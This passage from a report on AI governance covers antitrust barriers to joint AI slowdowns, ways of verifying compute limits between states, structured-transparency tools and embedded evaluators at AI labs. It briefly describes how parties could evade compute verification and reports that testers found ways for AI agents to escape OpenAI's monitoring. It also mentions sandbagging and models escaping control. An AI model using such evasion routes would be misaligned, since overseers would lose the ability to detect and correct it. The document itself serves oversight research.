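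The suspicion that a joint slowdown is a cartel has some basis. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The carmakers had the technology to do better, and their agreement left the public breathing dirtier air. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. Unlike the carmakers' agreement, an AI pause would be public from the start, but outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether the companies were trying to prevent harm or save money.

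Congress has come closer to granting an exemption than this hostility suggests. Earlier in 2026, senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). By September the politics looked worse. Huamani quotes Republican senator Josh Hawley telling a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate under an exemption.

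The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collected anonymous answers from a panel of antitrust specialists in November. Almost none wanted Congress to write an exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The most common view was that existing law could be enough if the agencies gave guidance, for example through business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Another panellist also preferred guidance to an exemption, but did not want the agencies to weigh safety against lost competition. *Professional Engineers* arguably forbids such weighing, and the panellist feared it would encourage companies to justify other restraints by citing other social goals.

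The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, and by June 2026 they had opened a joint public inquiry into the subject. Several respondents asked them to protect joint safety work by AI labs. Felstead wants any new guidelines to specify when a pause would come under the rule of reason instead of being illegal per se. In November the Chamber's panel was still asking for guidance. Even clear guidelines would only tell companies how the two agencies intended to act, and would not bind the subscribers suing in California.

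## Mutual verification

Even if antitrust law allowed a joint limit on AI training, each party would want to verify that the others were keeping to it. The parties can check each other, as the United States and Russia did with their nuclear missiles, or a standing agency can check all of them, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with civil nuclear material.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares verification by a rival state with verification by a third-party agency. A country may trust a third party more than a rival that has its own reasons to steal models or damage equipment. But a new agency takes longer to set up and lacks the intelligence services of a major state. One compromise is a national verification office that hires citizens of third countries to conduct its interviews.

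*The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in the year to stress-test each other's public models. Such tests can find dangerous behaviour, but they don't cover models that a company uses only internally, and a dishonest company might recognise the tester. Verifying a limit on training requires checks on the chips, because training happens inside data centres.

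### What the checks must achieve

Let *G* be the gain from cheating, *F* the penalty, and *p* the chance that the others detect it. Cheating doesn't pay if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first table, a developer that races while its rival paces gets 5 instead of 3, so *G* is 2. If the rival has a 90 percent chance of noticing, a penalty of 2.3 is enough to deter cheating. At 50 percent the penalty must exceed 4, and at 10 percent it must exceed 20. A rival that can punish only by racing again takes 2 points a round from the cheater, so at 10 percent it would have to keep racing for more than ten rounds. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and disadvantageous enough that compliance is the rational choice.

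A cheat will look for the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways to break a rule: building a secret cluster, running secret work on a known cluster, lying about declared work, and openly declaring a forbidden run, hoping nobody notices the problem. If inspectors would catch three of these 95 percent of the time and the fourth only 20 percent of the time, the probability of detection, *p*, is 20 percent, and more effort on the other three would not raise it.

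However, several weak methods used together can be much more likely to catch a violation than any one of them alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers: security features inside chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. If each had only a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and they failed independently, all six would miss it 12 percent of the time. Independence is doubtful for the last three, since a government that used a small, loyal and closely watched team would weaken all of them.

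The inequality also assumes that the penalty arrives in time. Breakout time is how long a defector needs to reach a decisive result after starting to cheat. For a training run,

breakout time = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second).

Suppose the decisive result takes 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Suppose each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. Then 10,000 chips would need 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 8 years, and 100,000 chips would need under 10 months. If inspectors took three months to discover the larger run and governments took two more to stop it, it would be about half finished.

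Better algorithms shorten the breakout time because they reach the same result with fewer operations. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. After two years at that pace, the run would need an eighth as many operations. The 10,000 chips would finish it in a year and the 100,000 chips in 36 days, long before the governments in the example could respond.

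The pace may have risen since then as AI takes over more AI research. Wagman wants a pact to treat that takeover as a warning sign. If the halving time fell to four months, two years of progress would cut the 100,000-chip run to less than five days. An agreement would therefore have to keep lowering its limit or also restrict research into better algorithms.

### Five checks on a training limit

Suppose two governments ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. Each declares its large clusters and what they are running, and the other checks the declarations. The table summarises which verification methods are ready, according to Baker and colleagues and to Scher and Thiergart's 2024 report for MIRI, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

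| Check | Usable now or soon | Needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Locating clusters | Chip registry, site visits, cameras | Chips that prove their own location |
| Accounting for computation | Limits on the data links between groups of chips | Sensors that show how much chips compute |
| Rerunning declared work | Little that rival states would both trust | Shared secure clusters, tests for fabricated records |
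| Inspections | Visits and staff interviews | Ways to examine models without exposing them |
| Whistleblowers | Confidential channels, rewards, regular meetings | Evidence that they work against a determined state |

Under Scher and Thiergart's plan, inspectors would start by locating AI chips. Each country would register its chips by owner and location. Inspectors would visit the sites, check that a random sample of the registered chips was there, and install cameras to show whether any left. New chips are easier to follow because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones. The millions of chips that companies already own are much harder to find because nobody has kept a central record of them. Inspectors would have to rely on owners' reports, intelligence and tips.

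Scher and Thiergart favour tracking chips rather than buildings because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. A violator may therefore not need a giant data centre that satellites can see.

Servers around the world might eventually locate chips by timing their replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds would put a chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. But each chip would need a secret key that nobody could extract, because another machine holding the key could answer in its place. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that such chips were at least two years away. A separate device fitted beside existing chips might take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install.

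The next task is to find out what the chips are doing, which compute accounting does by auditing their hours. In 30 days, 100,000 chips have 72 million chip-hours available. If their owner can account for only 66 million, the missing 6 million equal the full-time work of about 8,300 chips, which would take nine and a half years to complete the forbidden run. But if 20 such data centres each had the same gap and used those hours to train one model together, they could complete the run in under six months.

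The owner could also lie about how hard the chips worked. Power meters can't easily settle this, because an AI chip may use anything from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of its computing capacity, depending on the work and the software. Baker and colleagues call sensor-based accounting an unsolved technical problem, and keeping the margin of error small might require a sensor on every chip.

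Scher and Thiergart see more promise in a cruder method, which is to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions in text, but they could not efficiently train one large model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code, and it would need only minor changes to existing technology. It suits a pause better than a speed limit, though, because it would also prevent large training runs that the agreement permits.

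If large training runs are allowed, inspectors can check a declared run by repeating parts of it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training. An inspector picks a random segment between two neighbouring copies, reruns it from the earlier copy with the declared data and code, and checks whether the result approximately matches the later copy. If 1 percent of the segments are false, 300 random checks will find at least one of them with about 95 percent probability, because the probability that every check misses is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05.

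The number of checks hardly depends on the length of the run. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 percent of the work. Catching a fraud ten times smaller takes ten times as many checks, but a small fraud frees few chips. If a cheat falsified a fifth of the segments to hide a large project, 14 checks would be enough for the same 95 percent chance of detection.

This arithmetic holds only if an inspector can always tell a false segment from an honest one. Chips introduce small random differences, so rerunning an honest segment will not reproduce it exactly. If one honest segment in 1,000 failed by accident, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous results in stages, first asking for clarification, then running a focused investigation, then temporarily halting one cluster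 and eventually imposing partial penalties. Researchers have done only limited experiments on whether a skilled cheat could fabricate records that pass a rerun.

Reruns need a computer that both sides trust. One design is a small cluster that the inspecting country supplies and guards, while the host country controls everything that leaves the room. Only a short verdict is released, so the host's models stay secret. Cryptographic disclosure may one day allow the same check without guards. A short verdict also reveals little about how close the host is to its rival, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, knowing this can make a leader take more risks.

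Human inspectors can do a great deal without this equipment. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that inspectors work alongside lab and data-centre staff, examine hardware and research projects, and question employees. It compares an unapproved training run under these conditions to a plane trying to take off without air-traffic control noticing. The comparison fits declared sites better than secret ones, because inspectors can only watch sites they know about. Inspectors could also be spies, so host countries would want to accompany them everywhere, as they do in nuclear inspections.

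Employees see things that visiting inspectors don't. Baker and colleagues would let staff read some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet the inspectors regularly in person, which makes it harder for an employer to silence them. Rewards and anonymous reporting would also help. OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. If each of 287 people had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94 percent chance that at least one of them reported it. With a team of 30, the chance would be 26 percent.

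Real employees do not decide independently whether to speak up, and a government can pick people who will stay quiet and threaten those who might not. As AI does more of the research, fewer people will be there to notice anything. Baker and colleagues think some human witnesses would remain, because people still have to build and maintain the data centres.

Experts disagree about how soon these methods could work, largely because they assume different amounts of access. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports estimates for checks built into hardware that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), concludes that, even under pessimistic assumptions, states could check some agreements with existing hardware. It also concludes that verification for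 AI work in data centres generally should be possible within a few years, given serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think most of their methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. A government that refuses to admit inspectors would have to wait for the technology.

### Two agreements without a world agency

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, shows that rivals can verify arms limits by inspecting each other. It took effect in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier. The two governments exchanged data twice a year, notified each other when weapons moved, and could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. On some visits, the inspectors picked a missile and counted its warheads.

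A Bilateral Consultative Commission, with a delegation from each country, discussed disputes and technical questions. It could adopt practical measures only if both sides consented, and it could not punish anyone. By the four tests, it was far from being a central authority.

The commission could not save the treaty either. Both countries halted inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and called off a meeting of the commission that November. In February 2023, it suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and the United States began withholding data in response. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

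A party could therefore end the checks for reasons unrelated to missiles, and the other could do little except stop too. This was tolerable in the nuclear case because each side still had enough weapons to retaliate, whatever the other secretly added. An AI developer that expelled inspectors could finish a forbidden run in months on the figures above, or in weeks with better algorithms. An AI agreement on this model would need a response that both sides had agreed on in advance and could carry out quickly.

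Brazil and Argentina set up a more permanent system of mutual inspection. Both developed uranium enrichment outside international inspection, and each suspected the other of wanting a bomb. From 1987 their presidents visited each other's sensitive sites, and in 1991 the two governments founded the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows inspectors from each country to inspect the other's plants. A commission with two members from each country governs it.

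ABACC still operates alongside international inspectors. Brazil has hidden parts of its centrifuges to protect their design, so inspectors concentrate on the uranium that enters and leaves. AI inspectors would also face this problem, and compute accounting takes a similar approach by measuring chip-hours instead of reading code.

An AI agency set up the same way would belong to the governments it inspected, and neither could use it to rule the other. But Brazil and Argentina had less reason to cheat than the United States and China would. Neither was close to a weapon that would have settled their rivalry, and they were already becoming friendlier when they founded their agency. In the inequality, *G* was small, so a modest *p* and *F* were enough.

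### MIRI's draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), also written at MIRI, proposes a much stricter agreement that would last until humanity could develop superintelligence safely, potentially for decades. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern it, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and inspections. The two countries would also keep their own means of checking each other, so the draft combines mutual verification with a standing agency.

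The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The limit is this low because 16 chips, at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. A cluster of 10,000 chips would get there in three days. Quarterly visits would be too infrequent to catch it, so inspectors would need continuous access to the chips.

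The draft would also restrict algorithmic research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough for interviews and whistleblower programmes to cover. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

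This would close the biggest gap in a simple limit on compute, but it would come closer to creating a central authority than any arrangement described so far. Somebody would have to keep redefining dangerous research as the field changed, and each revision could expand the agency's mandate. Scher and colleagues let only a few governments modify the agreement so that it can adapt quickly. The United States and China could each block the other on the council, but other countries would have no such protection. Even if they stayed out, the coalition could impose sanctions on them and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects.

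Scher and colleagues think the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but admit that the political will does not exist yet. They also warn that progress in AI would make the agreement less effective, so a long delay could leave its design out of date.

### What the United States and China could do now

In September 2026, the United States and China took a much smaller first step, agreeing to continue talks on AI safety and proposing a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such a system depends on each side reporting its own problems. Under New START, inspectors and satellites could expose a false notification, but the proposed alert system has no equivalent yet.

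China has some of the institutions that would be needed. Over the past four years, Chinese regulators have built a mandatory system for registering and testing models (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). These records could become the declarations that American inspectors sample. But the regulators were at first mostly concerned with how AI spreads information online. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how treaties might fail in China, also warns that Chinese regulators can lack the independence or incentives to uphold national law, let alone a treaty. The essay finds a better precedent in civil nuclear power, where Chinese agencies already work alongside international inspectors.

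Some Chinese scholars also want outside checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in August, Dong argues that developers should keep tamper-evident records of which models they ran and what those models did, and that nobody should have to take their word for it.

The most recent joint study is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November. Its twelve authors include Chinese and Western researchers. They want to turn broad goals into concrete claims that each side can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They think verification could widen the scope for cooperation, but that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing, and discussion with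 officials and companies. For now, they think the two countries can mostly prepare, including through joint research on tools that both sides could trust.

This is more cautious than AI Frontiers' position that only political will is missing. The AI Frontiers article suggests that the United States slow its own development and offer China a reciprocal audit. Anthropic-style conditional promises lack a way for the other side to see whether the condition has been met, and the audit would provide one. But an audit that works only with near-total access would require each government to open its most valuable projects to its main rival, and many officials would refuse even if they wanted a slowdown. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommended in August that Washington use its dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures before either side needs them. This preparation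 would take little effort and would shorten the delay if the political mood changed.

### Outsiders

Checks between members don't constrain developers outside the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, but if China paused too, the next developer might need a couple of years. Adding one country would thus make the pause last perhaps four times as long, which is the main reason to start with two members rather than wait for two hundred.

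These estimates may be too generous, because outsiders do not have to start from scratch. Open-weight developers publish their model files, so anyone can run and modify the models. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and some months behind the strongest public ones. If training such a model had already used 90 percent of the computation needed for a decisive result, an outsider would need only the last 10 percent. In the earlier example, that would cut the breakout time of a 10,000-chip cluster from 8 years to under 10 months. The 90 percent is an illustration, and nobody knows how far a published model would take a developer towards superintelligence.

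An agreement that included China would cover the source of the best open-weight models, but it would have to specify whether members could keep publishing them. Allowing publication would give outsiders a better starting point with every release, while banning it would take away a tool that many small companies and universities depend on and leave the strongest models with a few large developers.

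Dependence on American models can also slow other developers during a pause, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues of Chinese ones. The gap would then close more slowly than Scher and colleagues' figures imply. This argument is weaker for an outsider that can make its own discoveries, particularly with AI that does research.

Members could limit such an outsider's supply of chips. The outsider might still rent computing capacity in a third country, a loophole the UN Scientific Advisory Board mentions, so the restriction would also have to cover cloud companies. Chips that members could switch off remotely would make the restriction tighter.

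Even a well-enforced limit would weaken over time as chips became cheaper and algorithms improved. Baker and colleagues therefore doubt that verification can keep any particular capability out of reach indefinitely. They see its role as overseeing the frontier, so that governments can understand new capabilities and prepare defences before others acquire them. A pause by the United States and China would give them an estimated couple of years to do this.

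## Structured transparency

A developer that opens its code and data to inspectors may lose its secrets to a rival, so it has good reason to refuse. If developers agree, the inspectors end up knowing more about the whole field than any developer does. They could favour one side or sell what they know, and they would be a target for thieves. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported two near-misses in its own security this year. In March, attackers stole a key to public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, METR caught attackers probing its servers and trying to reach internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive.

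Structured transparency lets an outsider learn one agreed fact without seeing the rest of the data. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) describes it as enforcing rules, chosen in advance, about who should know what, when they should know it, and how they may use it. The idea is much older than the name. In a secret ballot, everyone learns the totals but not how anyone else voted, and a bomb-sniffing dog can check a bag for explosives without anyone opening it.

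A developer that publishes its training records lets everybody use them for any purpose and cannot take them back, which Trask and colleagues call the copy problem. Facts also tend to come in bundles, so a driver who shows a licence to prove their age reveals everything else on the card. A trusted third party could look at the whole bundle and report only the relevant fact, but it would then know more than anyone else, and somebody would have to oversee it.

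### One question from start to finish

Suppose again that two governments have banned training runs above 10²⁷ operations, and one wants to check whether a run in the other's territory stayed under the limit. Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, and this check needs all five.

1. Flow governance determines who may use the information, for what, and who can change those rules. The governments agree on the question, the limit, who gets the answer and how often anyone may ask.
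2. Input verification shows that data came from the right source. Each chip counts the operations it performs and signs the count with a secret key, so the developer can't substitute invented counts.
3. Input privacy lets somebody process data without seeing it. The developer encrypts the counts and sends them to a sealed computer, which adds them up using a short program that both governments have read.
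4. Output verification shows that the processing was correct. The sealed computer issues a signed certificate that identifies the program and the data it used.
5. Output privacy stops the recipient from working backwards from the answer to the data. The program releases only "under" or "over" and deletes the total.

| Party | What it learns |
|---|---|
| Developer | The verdict, and exactly what the checker will receive |
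| Checker | The verdict, and evidence that registered chips produced the counts and the agreed program added them up, but not the total, the code, the training data or the model |
| Public | The verdict and the program, if the governments publish them. Without a trusted list of the chips' keys, people must take the governments' word that the counts are genuine |

Today's chips are not ready for this. Baker and colleagues say that verification using chips' built-in features still faces unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust.

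Even if the chips worked perfectly, a developer could exploit the wording of the question. It could train a model with 6 × 10²⁶ operations, save it, and continue with another 6 × 10²⁶ in what it calls a new run. Both runs would pass, though the model took 1.2 × 10²⁷ operations in total. The program would therefore have to check whether each run started from an earlier model. The program also receives only the counts that the developer hands over, so the governments would still need to account for every chip.

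The checker could also cheat by asking repeatedly with different limits, since each answer would halve the range in which the total might lie. Ten answers would locate the total to within about 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of the limit, so the rules must restrict the number of questions as well as their content.

### What the tools cost

The sealed computer in the example could be a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* (Zhu et al., 2024) reports that this protection slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. But both sides must trust the manufacturer, which would be difficult for Beijing if the manufacturer is American. They must also trust whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract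 secret keys from recent Intel and AMD enclaves, with less than $1,000 worth of equipment attached to the memory. A developer has this kind of access to its own data centre, so the enclave would need guards or a neutral site.

A zero-knowledge proof mathematically certifies that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and nobody has to trust the computer that produced it. Proofs are quick to check but very slow to produce. Sun, Li and Zhang's *zkLLM* (2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove that a language model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had processed one input correctly. Proving that training was correct is harder still. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for each training step of an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters, although anyone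 could check the proof in 130 milliseconds. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was already more than ten thousand times as large. Researchers have probably found faster methods since, but covering a frontier training run would still require an enormous speedup.

The question about the limit is much easier, because the proof only has to cover adding up the chips' counts and comparing the sum with 10²⁷. But the proof wouldn't show that the counts themselves are accurate, so the governments would still have to trust the chips.

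Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result together while each keeps its own input secret. Suppose labs A, B and C have used 5, 8 and 3 units of compute and want to know the total. Each lab splits its number into three random pieces that add up to it, keeps one and sends one to each of the others.

| | Piece held by A | Piece held by B | Piece held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
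| A's 5 | 9 | −7 | 3 |
| B's 8 | −4 | 10 | 2 |
| C's 3 | 6 | 1 | −4 |
| Sum | 11 | 4 | 1 |

Each lab announces only the sum of the pieces it holds, and these sums add up to the total, 11 + 4 + 1 = 16. Addition takes little computation this way, but complex calculations can be slow. *PUMA* (2023) reports that generating one token (a word or part of a word) with a 7-billion-parameter model took about five minutes. The labs also have to trust one another not to collude. A and B could subtract their combined numbers from 16 and learn that C used 3, however good the cryptography was.

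Random noise can hide C's number. If the labs published 16 plus or minus a random amount, A and B couldn't be sure of C's share. Adding noise takes almost no computation, but it makes the answer less accurate. This tradeoff works well for statistics about millions of people, since one person barely changes the total. With three labs, noise large enough to hide a 3 would make the total almost useless.

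### Remote audits

The non-profit OpenMined, where Trask and several co-authors worked on these ideas, builds software to implement them. *Syft 0.5* (2021) describes a version that combines several of the tools above. With software of this kind, an outside researcher can write a query using made-up data, and the company can review it and run it on the real data, so that only the result leaves the company's servers. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) describes a particular benefit for small organisations, which could audit information that they have no right to see directly.

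Beers and Toner describe two pilots in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). In one, organised with the Christchurch Call, an international initiative against terrorist content online, outside researchers used OpenMined's system to study social-media recommendation algorithms. The other, with the UK's AI Safety Institute, tested a way to evaluate a model without showing the evaluator's questions to the developer or the developer's model to the evaluator. Both pilots showed that the procedure can work with willing partners, but they did not test it against a company that wanted to hide something and could reject an awkward query or load incomplete data.

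Evaluators also query unreleased models remotely without any special cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company gave outside testers secure access to early versions of GPT-5 before releasing it. Remote access protects the model, and where necessary OpenAI also protected the testers' questions by agreeing to keep no record of them. Some testers could also check the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. But OpenAI reviewed and approved what testers published, and the contract excerpts it released treated the agreement's terms as confidential. Readers of a tester's report therefore might not learn how much OpenAI had let the tester see.

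### Evaluators inside the companies

Tests of a finished model can miss problems that arise much earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the attack on Hugging Face. A misaligned model can also do damage inside a company long before release, and the extent of that damage depends heavily on how well the company monitors the model.

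Human evaluators who work inside a company can follow up on things nobody thought to ask about. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let such evaluators in. Amodei called "ongoing, employee-like access" the key step for verifying any commitment to pace, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops.

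Anthropic has done most of what it promised so far. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun work, alongside evaluators from SecureBio and Accenture. A Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, gives the terms. Six METR researchers get roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and the company encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data and model designs, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Earlier terms were much weaker. Anthropic could have blocked *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic,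 Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's assessment of the company's reasoning, though it redacted nothing.

METR has also published a more intrusive assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything non-public, a broader right than in the October terms. METR could disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence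 it could and could not discuss.

Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which differed in part from Anthropic's. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Independent judgement is useful for an if-then commitment because a developer has an incentive to overlook the trigger for its own restrictions.

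OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 16 November, it announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The published terms vary:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | Roughly the tools of Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed areas, with limits on which staff they can talk to | A handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected tests |
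| Publication | No veto, redactions in narrow categories | Redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions of non-public material, and no results about internal models |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or the evaluators can establish it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem to have permission to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.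 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's pledge, although it may have met its commitments on auditors under the White House accord.

In the one clear case of a company matching another's promise, the match was only partial two months later. Still, Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused, and will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Limited access can also produce results. Before these agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitored its AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape the monitoring, and OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to every reinforcement-learning run of its most capable models.

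Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) raises a deeper objection to structured transparency. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, so companies don't make claims about it that an evaluator could clearly confirm or refute. Cotra fears that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgements, and wants the evidence itself to be open. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial answer by proposing that developers state their safety claims precisely so that evaluators can try to disprove them. Cotra's objection is weak for a question like "was the run under 10²⁷ operations?", which structured transparency can answer without revealing secrets. It is much stronger for "is this model safe?", because structured transparency can't make a vague question precise.

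### Who chooses the questions

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. A developer with this power can avoid the questions most likely to embarrass it. If one agency instead chose the questions for every developer, it might begin with compute totals and go on to ask about customers, employees or the political opinions that a model expresses. The agency could defend each addition on the grounds that no raw data would leave the developer's premises. Cost would do little to restrain it, since a new query may take only a few lines of code, while a new inspection takes staff and travel. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can centralise information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement that the verification tools make possible.

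The parties could apply the same principle to the questions by having the sealed computer run a new program only if enough parties had signed it. Suppose that each of five independent reviewers has a 10% chance of approving an abusive question and a 90% chance of approving a sensible one, and that their reply times are exponentially distributed with a mean of ten days.

| Who must approve | Abusive question passes | Sensible question passes | Average wait for enough replies |
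|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | 90% | 10 days |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99% | 8 days |
| All five | 0.001% | 59% | 23 days |

Requiring approval from three of five reviewers is safer than using a single reviewer and no slower, because there is no need to wait for the two slowest replies. Requiring all five gives the most protection against abuse, but it's slow and lets any party block questions about itself. The advantage of the three-of-five rule depends on the reviewers being independent. If three of them belong to one alliance, that alliance alone decides which questions are approved.

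Even eight days could be too long, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might finish a forbidden run in less than five if algorithms improved quickly. The parties would therefore have to approve routine questions before the agreement began and vote only on new ones. They could also let any one party ask an emergency question from a short list, provided that the permission expired after one use and the other parties immediately learned who had asked.

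## Polycentric and federated oversight

In polycentric oversight, several independent decision-making centres oversee the same field, overlap, and adjust to one another. They share the whole job of oversight, not just a single decision, as when three of five reviewers must approve a question.

The term "polycentric" comes from a dispute about American cities. Reformers in the 1950s saw chaos in metropolitan areas full of small towns and water districts, and wanted one large government for each area. In *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren (1961) called this ideal "Gargantua". They argued that formally independent bodies can work as a system if they compete, sign contracts with one another, cooperate, and take the conflicts they can't settle to a shared forum such as a court. Bodies that ignore one another are fragmented,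 so the number of regulators in a country does not show whether its oversight is polycentric.

Federated oversight adds shared minimum rules, which local bodies apply and may exceed. Without these rules, or if nobody checks that local bodies apply them, oversight fragments again.

In the 1970s Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested reformers' theory that large central police departments work better than small ones. In several American cities, they found no case in which a large central department did better than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. But radio communication and crime laboratories worked more efficiently when a few producers served everybody. By analogy, several AI regulators might share a few expensive testing laboratories without merging.

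### Valencia's canals

Elinor Ostrom is best known for her work on common-pool resources, such as fisheries and irrigation systems, where one person's use leaves less for others and it is hard to keep people out. She first looked for specific rules that made their institutions last, and gave up because successful communities used such different ones. In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) instead identified eight broader principles. The irrigated plain around Valencia, in Spain, is one of her cases:

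| Principle | How Valencia's farmers meet it |
|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | The right to water belongs to particular plots |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Different rules apply in abundance, ordinary low water and drought |
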